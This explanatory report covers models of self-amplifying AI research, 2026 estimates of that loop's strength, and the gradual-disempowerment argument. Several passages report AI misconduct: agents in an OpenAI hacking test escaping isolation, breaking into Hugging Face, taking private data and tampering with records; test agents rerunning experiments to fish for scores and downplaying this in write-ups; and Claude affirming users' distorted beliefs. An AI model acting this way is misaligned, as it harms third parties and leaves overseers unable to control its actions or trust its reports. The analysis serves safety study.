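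Data limits what a model can learn. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory test. Chan and colleagues think AI research is closer to mathematics and programming, since agents can quickly test whether a change helped.

A bottleneck can make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the computing power used in that step cuts the total from 100 units to 75, which makes training a third more efficient. Halving it again cuts the total to 62.5, a further gain of only a fifth. The total never falls below 50, however good the AI becomes.

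Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that improvements in both capability and efficiency have to keep up. He divides research into many tasks, and the final result depends on all of them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Many earlier models combine the two, which implies that enough first-year students together could do better research than a leading scientist.

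If AI improves only in efficiency, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law describes. (The limit in Tadepalli's model is higher than Amdahl's, because its tasks can partly substitute for one another.) Improving only in capability leaves too few AI workers for the tasks they can do. A company with enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers still has 10,000 when a new model learns to do more kinds of task, so it has to spread them more thinly. Each kind of improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of research, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

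An acceleration could also stay largely inside AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for acceleration in algorithms depends only on narrow capabilities. An AI system might keep getting better at speeding up training code without getting much better at running a hospital.

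The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well has an extra term, which is negative if each gain in efficiency improves them less than the last. If that term is −0.2, the earlier total of 1.1 falls to 0.9, and algorithms would improve at an increasing rate while growth in broad ability slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because programs and proofs are easy to check. A narrow system might still happen to find something with wide uses, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

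### Full automation

Full automation of research, which Good's argument took as its starting point, is neither enough for self-amplification nor necessary for it.

Automating all of a laboratory's research is not enough to make its progress accelerate. In a model that Chan and colleagues use, the size of the AI workforce is proportional to the quality of the laboratory's software, so doubling the quality doubles the workforce. Suppose that the extra workers partly duplicate each other's efforts and raise research output only 1.52 times. If research also becomes twice as hard, the growth rate of software quality falls to 76 per cent of what it was, and it falls by the same proportion with each further doubling.

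In Tadepalli's model, research can accelerate even if people always do some of it, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough. Under Amdahl's law, each halving of that share doubles the limit on the speed-up, so the limit can keep rising fast enough to sustain the acceleration. Burtsev's χ can likewise be high with many people involved, as long as they check and use AI's work efficiently.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from "automatability", meaning that AI could match human researchers at the same cost. Regulation or slow adoption might keep people in research jobs long after AI could do them.

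### Growth to infinity

Some equations for the loop reach infinity on a definite date. In the example with a total elasticity of 1.1, efficiency that initially grows at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year becomes infinite after 20 years if the elasticity stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. Chan and colleagues use it for a much less extreme event, in which years of progress take months or less, so authors who disagree about whether an explosion is possible may mean different things by the term.

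Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of self-improvement produce infinities mostly because they leave out time. His key quantity is the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. He illustrates it with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work of speeding them up. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

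If no doubling can take less than a week, because a factory has to make the new chips, then at most 52 doublings fit into a year and the speed stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks to zero quickly enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time stopped falling, and eventually level off.

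Even if a quantity truly goes to infinity, that could be unremarkable, depending on what the quantity is. A system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity has stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks, but it might be very bad at others.

### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes another threshold, which he calls the crossover, after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. He describes the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement).

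R measures how research responds to the next improvement in AI, so it can be above or below 1 whether or not the system has passed the crossover, where AI does most of the work. Suppose that AI does 80 of every 100 units of research, and a 1 per cent improvement in AI makes its contribution 1 per cent larger. Total research then rises by 0.8 per cent. If the same improvement makes further progress 1 per cent harder, R is 0.8, and the gains fade even though the system is past the crossover. In another system, AI does only 30 of the 100 units, but a 1 per cent improvement lets people hand it many new tasks, and its contribution rises by 5 per cent. Total research rises by 1.5 per cent. If further progress again becomes 1 per cent harder, R is 1.5, and the loop amplifies itself while people still do most of the work.

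Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff therefore needs more than the crossover. As outlined in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, it also assumes that optimisation power grows ever faster after the crossover and that recalcitrance does not grow much before superintelligence. The second assumption is a claim about hardening, and Burtsev's example shows what happens when it is false.

### Where people come into it

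Neither Burtsev's model nor that of Cunningham and colleagues has a variable for human influence. Both treat people as a resource. In the economic model, people supply hours of research labour, and an hour counts the same whether or not the person working it could stop the project. In Burtsev's, people contribute to the research effort r, and their reviews help to determine χ.

Human choices are external factors in these models. Sienicki and Sienicki list human decisions, along with energy, data and hardware, as possible limits on a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues report, for example, that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The residents who objected had influence over what was built near them, but in an equation their success would appear only as a smaller supply of computing power.

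People can still have a great deal of influence above the threshold. In the worked example, R starts at 1.5. If a safety committee required human review of more of the AI's proposals and χ fell from 0.6 to 0.36, R would drop to 0.9 and the loop would stop amplifying itself. Doubling the delay to a year instead would leave R unchanged but halve the maximum rate of amplification to about 0.41. Cutting the budget would slow progress without changing R. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities can rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research work in data centres. They argue that governments have to prepare such measures in advance because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

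One laboratory's restraint may not be enough to stop the amplification. In the example of two laboratories, suppose that A weakens its own loop from 0.7 to 0.5 while everything else stays the same. The pair's reproduction number falls from 1.1 to about 1.01, which is still above the threshold. If both laboratories instead reduce their own loops to 0.55, the number falls to 0.95, which is below it.

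Strong amplification can reduce people's influence by leaving them less time to act. In Burtsev's scenario without feedback, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law could pass 36 laws, one after another, between AGI and superintelligence. It could pass five in the weak scenario, one in the transient scenario and none in the rapid scenario. Even in the rapid scenario, it might still have influence if it had passed a suitable law beforehand. How much influence it loses depends on the speed of the institution as well as the speed of the loop.

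People can also lose influence when the loop is well below the threshold. Suppose R stays at 0.5 for a decade, and AI improves mainly because companies keep spending more. The staff of a government agency that must license each new model struggle to interpret the test results, so the agency adopts an AI evaluator supplied by one of the developers, and its own specialists gradually leave. By the end, the agency would license a dangerous model as readily as a safe one, like the board that could not tell its training runs apart, even though nothing in either set of equations has changed.

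In a real incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, people lost some control of AI agents while the research loop still appeared too weak to sustain its own acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People could still respond, and OpenAI worked with Hugging Face to deal with the incident while outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour. The incident required capable agents and weak containment, but not a research loop that amplified itself.

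## How strong the AI research loop is in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues applied their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to public data and found that the loop had a little over half the strength it would need. The data are rough, and replacing one input with another published estimate is enough to move the estimate past the threshold.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

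The calibration breaks the loop into three links and multiplies their strengths together.

The effect of research effort on algorithmic efficiency can be estimated by comparing their growth rates. A 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, found that efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers and computing power, the main ingredients of research effort, have each roughly tripled each year too. If progress has been steady, the ratio of the two growth rates shows how much an increase in effort eventually raises efficiency. The ratio is 1, so 1 per cent more effort eventually brings 1 per cent more efficiency.

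Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much efficiency gains raise capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across models, 1 per cent more training compute is associated with a score about 0.065 points higher, and twice the compute with a score about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an efficiency gain raises the score as much as an equal increase in training compute.

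There is almost no direct evidence of how much greater capability increases research effort, but it is possible to calculate how large the effect would have to be to sustain an acceleration. If 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's capability score, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by more than 1 per cent. A whole point must then raise it by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gain takes less than four weeks on average.

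Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers any faster, so the estimate starts from no gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff estimated that AI raised their output to about four times its unaided level. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Meeting the condition would have required about a tenfold increase. Expressed as a recursive reproduction number, the loop's strength is about 0.6.

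### How far the inputs move the result

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. The fourfold figure also describes people's own tasks, and research needs chips as well as labour. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that estimate, if companies divide their money sensibly, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. The fourfold figure and the 16-point gap also involve different models, since the staff were judging Claude Mythos Preview and the gap ends at Opus 4.8.

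The result could be higher, because the tripling of efficiency covers only pretraining, and a 2026 estimate for all stages of training is tenfold a year. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower the return on each unit of effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The table recalculates the result with such changes, though the fivefold growth in research effort is only an illustration.

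| Inputs | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.5 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.4 |
| AI doubles staff output | 15% | 4% | 0.3 |
| AI quadruples staff output, and labour is a third of costs | 15% | 3% | 0.2 |
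| Same, and efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 3% | 0.4 |

The loop is above 1 only under the tenfold estimate, and it falls below 1 after correcting for labour's share of costs. On these figures, the loop was probably below that threshold over the period as a whole.

That leaves open where it stood at the end of the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If staff output grew by only a fifth over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold increase came with the last eight, then each of the later points would have brought roughly the gain that the threshold requires.

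### What the laboratories report

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each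 model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model 51 per cent of the time, and that of the best April 2026 model 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the improvement between models is more informative than their win over people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in the company's research organisation. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

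The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them without needing any help, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Part of the growth in AI's output therefore comes from higher spending.

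These percentages measure how much AI does now, whereas the loop's strength is how much faster research would go if AI became slightly better. Suppose a project needs one monitoring task and one piece of serving code, and success at each is independent of the other. Agents would finish both unaided in about 20 per cent of projects. Perfect monitoring would raise that to only 25 per cent, while doubling the success rate for serving code would raise it to 40 per cent. Research can therefore speed up when the average success rate over all tasks barely rises, or gain little when that average rises a lot.

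Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to AI agents. If better agents lead them to delegate harder tasks, the agents' success rate can fall even as AI contributes more.

Volume is a flawed measure for a different reason, because it includes work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the estimate overstates what the company gained. OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to lag behind its own figures, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up more and more of researchers' time.

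### A doubling in speed

An outside measurement of total progress is more informative, and METR made one at Anthropic in the autumn. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

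Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a loop below the threshold could also double the speed of progress. With a strength of 0.5, each unit of progress made by people and chips leads to another half unit through AI, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two, so progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that speed. If the loop is below the threshold and AI is responsible for the whole speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to strengths of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling on its way to much higher speeds, so we cannot distinguish the two from one measurement.

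The speed-up may also be narrower than a single index suggests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of capability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### Tests of open-ended research

Two groups have tested whether agents can do a whole research project, including the parts that no computer can score. The agents' results were much less impressive.

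*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen the published method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the published method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure was 15 per cent after adjusting for time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

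Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. A person would have to check all such work before using it, which in Burtsev's model means that less of AI's gain carries through each cycle of the loop.

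Newer models did better. The training data for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the human method, and Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of it without attribution. Neither model fully matched the original, so they still have difficulty carrying out an idea even when someone else supplies it. But the experiment covers only one method, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. A fairer comparison would also count the many ideas human researchers have that fail.

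In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. The agent had $3,000 of model use, additional processor time and six days. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as they would any submission, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

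The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Instead, the agents failed at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and neither used half of its budget for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

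The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, either of which could have biased them. Two projects are also a small sample. But the agents' own reviews also never recommended acceptance, through about fifteen rounds of revision.

METR found a similar weakness in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

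Agents have done far better on research that can be scored automatically. Anthropic had agents look for ways to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent for roughly $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

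How much this matters for the loop depends on how much AI progress needs the judgement that the agents lacked. Anthropic thinks that little of it does. It says that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say that they do not know how much of the leading companies' work is of that sort. Anthropic also argues that its gains would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because each person could steer far more work. More work per person speeds up research, but that alone does not put the loop above the threshold.

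### Diminishing returns and scarce chips

Published estimates of how quickly research gets harder vary widely. In the calibration, 1 per cent more research effort eventually brings 1 per cent more efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of past efficiency gains, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole of training. With research effort growing threefold a year, these imply returns between 0.4 and 2.1 per cent. The difference would be decisive if AI did all the research, its workforce grew in step with efficiency and chips were no constraint, because a return above 1 per cent would then be enough for the loop to amplify itself.

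Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether automating AI research would cause explosive progress in software. Cunningham and colleagues cite that study and an earlier one as evidence that past software discoveries have not made new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate by itself. Any acceleration would need the extra contribution from AI.

There is some direct evidence that agents run out of ideas. METR measured how much they could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as their budgets grew. Early improvements were cheap, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending in a run. Spending on people kept producing improvements for much longer, at around $2,500 for each 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches. The agents' results come from a single run and show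 the effect of spending more on the same model. A better model might find improvements that this one could not, and the core loop depends on that effect.

Chips are the other suspected limit. By one estimate, experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, so the strength of the loop depends heavily on whether more AI researchers could make progress without running more experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this by studying how companies had responded to changes in the cost of researchers relative to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, judged the results inconclusive.

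Those who expect a bottleneck can point to newer work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who find that pretraining algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. This fits the worry that better algorithms would achieve less if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies have been scaling up all along, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs. If the supply of chips were fixed, companies would have a strong reason to look for such methods, and AI researchers could do that work.

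An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that chips are already scarce. New security restrictions cut the computing power for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on Astra-class models by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. METR did not see a bottleneck at Anthropic, but a shortage can stay hidden while supply is growing quickly, and it would show up if that growth slowed.

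### What measurements would decide the matter

The most useful experiment would measure how extra capability affects researchers' productivity, a measurement the calibration lacks. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to do this. For example, a company could give half of its research teams the newest model and the other half one that scores four points lower, with the same number of chips, and compare how much each half improves the company's next model. If each point adds 9 per cent, the teams with the newer model would achieve about 41 per cent more. At the threshold of 15 per cent, they would achieve about 75 per cent more. The trial would need many teams and a long period because research produces results slowly and unevenly. A company racing its competitors may also be reluctant to withhold its best model from half its researchers.

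The companies' accounts already contain some of the other missing figures, which nobody outside knows: how the companies split research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, and how much computing power their models since 2024 have taken to train. With those figures, economists could replace the threefold growth rates that the calibration assumes and find out whether the tenfold estimate is right. That estimate is the only one in the table that puts the loop above 1.

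Repeating METR's measurement would also help. If Anthropic's progress is still about twice as fast as before in a year, with staff and chips growing at their usual rates, the loop is probably below the threshold. A rise to four times and then eight would be hard to explain without a loop above the threshold, unless spending had also jumped. Tests like those of Epoch AI and of Kirgis and colleagues need to cover many more projects and count how often people fail at the same problems. Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how automated each one is from 0 to 5, which could show where human work still slows the other tasks.

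To learn whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop, a company could randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power its teams get. That is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking the company's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers without adding chips would bring almost no extra progress, adding AI researchers would run into the same limit.

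## How widespread use of AI could displace human influence

People could lose influence through the deployment loop even if the research loop never amplifies itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for this. It argues that people as a whole could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if each AI system did what its owner asked and none schemed against people. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do.

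### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting, and the systems also depend on their labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
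4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can lead to losses over others.
6. If these losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because she can pay for it, not because she gives them orders. She has money because an employer needs her work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Companies therefore have to please people as customers and keep them as workers, whether or not anyone protests. No large economy has ever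 run without human labour, so nobody knows how well votes and protests would work on their own.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI might take over the new tasks as well. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster rival, and employing people brings rules on pay and safety that do not apply to software. Expecting AI to replace people could also make it more likely. A student who expects AI to be drafting contracts by the time she qualifies may decide against law, and a firm that expects the same may train fewer lawyers. There would then be fewer human lawyers to hire, which would make AI more attractive.

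Wages could rise for much of the time that AI is taking over human work. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. In this model, wages grow at first because cheap AI work on the other tasks makes human work more valuable. They collapse before automation is complete because too many people compete for the few tasks left to them.

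Cultural beliefs, customs and stories have needed human minds to spread, so those that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to cultural works could weaken this limit. A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies later reproduced the character after a few lines of prompting.

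Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to avoid giving orders that soldiers would refuse. Political scientists call countries that live off income such as oil revenue "rentier states". Their governments can buy the loyalty of powerful groups without taxing the public, which makes them more independent of their citizens.

The fourth claim concerns harm that is already profitable. For example, a social media company earns more when people find it hard to stop scrolling, and AI could identify what holds each person's attention faster than human designers can.

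The last claim covers both relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while AI controls a growing share of resources and decisions. Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, describes a similar life of luxury without power. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

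### Following the tax money round the loop

In a hypothetical country, the government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and spending. If half the workers stopped working, revenue would fall by 40 per cent, so the government has a strong reason to listen to them. AI companies then take over most of the work. Revenue rises to $150 billion, but only $15 billion of it comes from workers. If half of the remaining workers stopped working, revenue would fall by only 5 per cent. A single company that paid a tenth of the country's taxes could reduce revenue by twice as much by moving abroad.

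If many people lose their wages, the government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Households would depend on a government that no longer depends on them for money. Officials who wanted to discourage a protest could threaten to stop the payments.

The companies, meanwhile, want permission to use AI in more hospitals, courts and schools. They can afford lobbyists and advertising, and they run the assistants from which many people get their news. Some voters come to like the idea, and others cannot agree on what to oppose. The legislature relaxes the rules. The police buy AI surveillance, which makes protests easier to prevent and leaves fewer officers who might refuse an order. Under the relaxed rules, companies replace more workers, the share of revenue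 that comes from wages falls again, and the public is in a weaker position when the companies next seek looser rules.

Several of these links have precedents. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between social systems can carry influence that is good or bad for people, so it would be a mistake to count on one system to correct another. This is a good reason to expect losses to spread, but we don't know how far. People might resist at every link, and nobody has measured how much of a loss in one system carries over to the next.

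### The enrichment paradox

Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, put numbers on one part of the loop. Their model in *The enrichment paradox*, published in March 2026, follows human skill, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Both range from 0 to 1. In the averaged version of the model, which treats everyone as alike, they change according to

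dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

In the first equation, people learn at rate α by doing the tasks they have kept, and forget at rate β in proportion to what they delegate. Learning also depends on existing skill, and the small number ε lets people who have lost all their skill slowly start learning again. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. Delegation grows at a rate set by γ when AI is better than people, and it also grows because people copy one another, with strength δ.

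The paper's baseline values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01. At these values, people with a skill of 0.8 who delegate a tenth of their tasks gain about 0.007 per time step from practice and lose about 0.002 through disuse, so their skill improves. If they delegate half, they gain 0.004 and lose 0.012, so it declines.

When K is below 1, the system has two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. Which state a population reaches depends on its initial skill and delegation. With K at 0.9 and both γ and δ at 0.5, people who begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent of tasks return to full skill. Those who begin at 0.8 and delegate 10 per cent become completely dependent on the same AI. When K reaches 1, full skill is no longer stable, and even a little delegation grows.

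Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals with some randomness in how they learned and delegated. They ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K between 0.50 and 0.99. Every run lasted 200 steps and began with an average skill of about 0.8 and about 10 per cent delegation. They took the average skill over the last 20 steps as the result.

| AI capability, K | Human skill at the end |
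|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Final skill falls fastest near K = 0.85, where it drops by about 0.12 for a 0.01 rise in K. Park and colleagues call this value K* and describe it as a critical threshold. The "paradox" is that a better tool leaves its users worse off, much as extra food destabilises a population in some ecological models.

K* is the steepest point on a simulated curve, and any falling curve has such a point. The researchers call it a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it in a society. The averaged equations change stability only at K = 1, but in the simulation chance can push people into dependence below that value. The starting point probably matters too, because people begin with a skill of 0.8, so any AI with K above 0.8 is better than they are from the first step. When the researchers varied the other settings, K*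 ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

Park and colleagues estimate K from test scores, which are a poor guide to how much people delegate to AI. Hospitals did not put GPT-4 in charge of patients, for example, even though it matched human experts on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The estimate divides AI systems' scores on four tests by those of human experts, which gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4. Taken literally, the model would mean that society passed the threshold in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released.

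The model is also based on little data. For each of four fields, such as endoscopy, the researchers fitted the forgetting rate to a single measured decline, and an equation with one adjustable parameter can match any single measurement. They also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. The equation did better than simpler curves after the researchers accounted for the number of adjustable parameters. But much else changed in schools over those years, and the scores come from before chatbots were common in classrooms.

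In the model, people keep more skill if they have to do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two-fifths raised it to 0.53. Recovery may also be faster than the paper suggests. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps without AI for people with no skill to get halfway back, but the equation gives about 92. Recovery would still take about four times as long as loss, since people lose half their skill in about 23 steps under full delegation.

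### Evidence from people who use AI

The largest study of actual use is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for three risks: that it would distort the user's view of reality, that the user would leave moral judgements to the AI, and that the user would hand over decisions that should reflect their own values.

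Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically a user proposed a belief, such as being the target of a conspiracy, and Claude confirmed it emphatically. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me".

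These figures are approximate. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The study also looked at each conversation alone, so it would miss someone who regretted a decision a month later, and could count someone who said they would send a message but never did. Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

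The study offers some evidence of a feedback loop. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Training models to earn such ratings might encourage more of the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that scores answers during training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers by much. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were leaving ratings.

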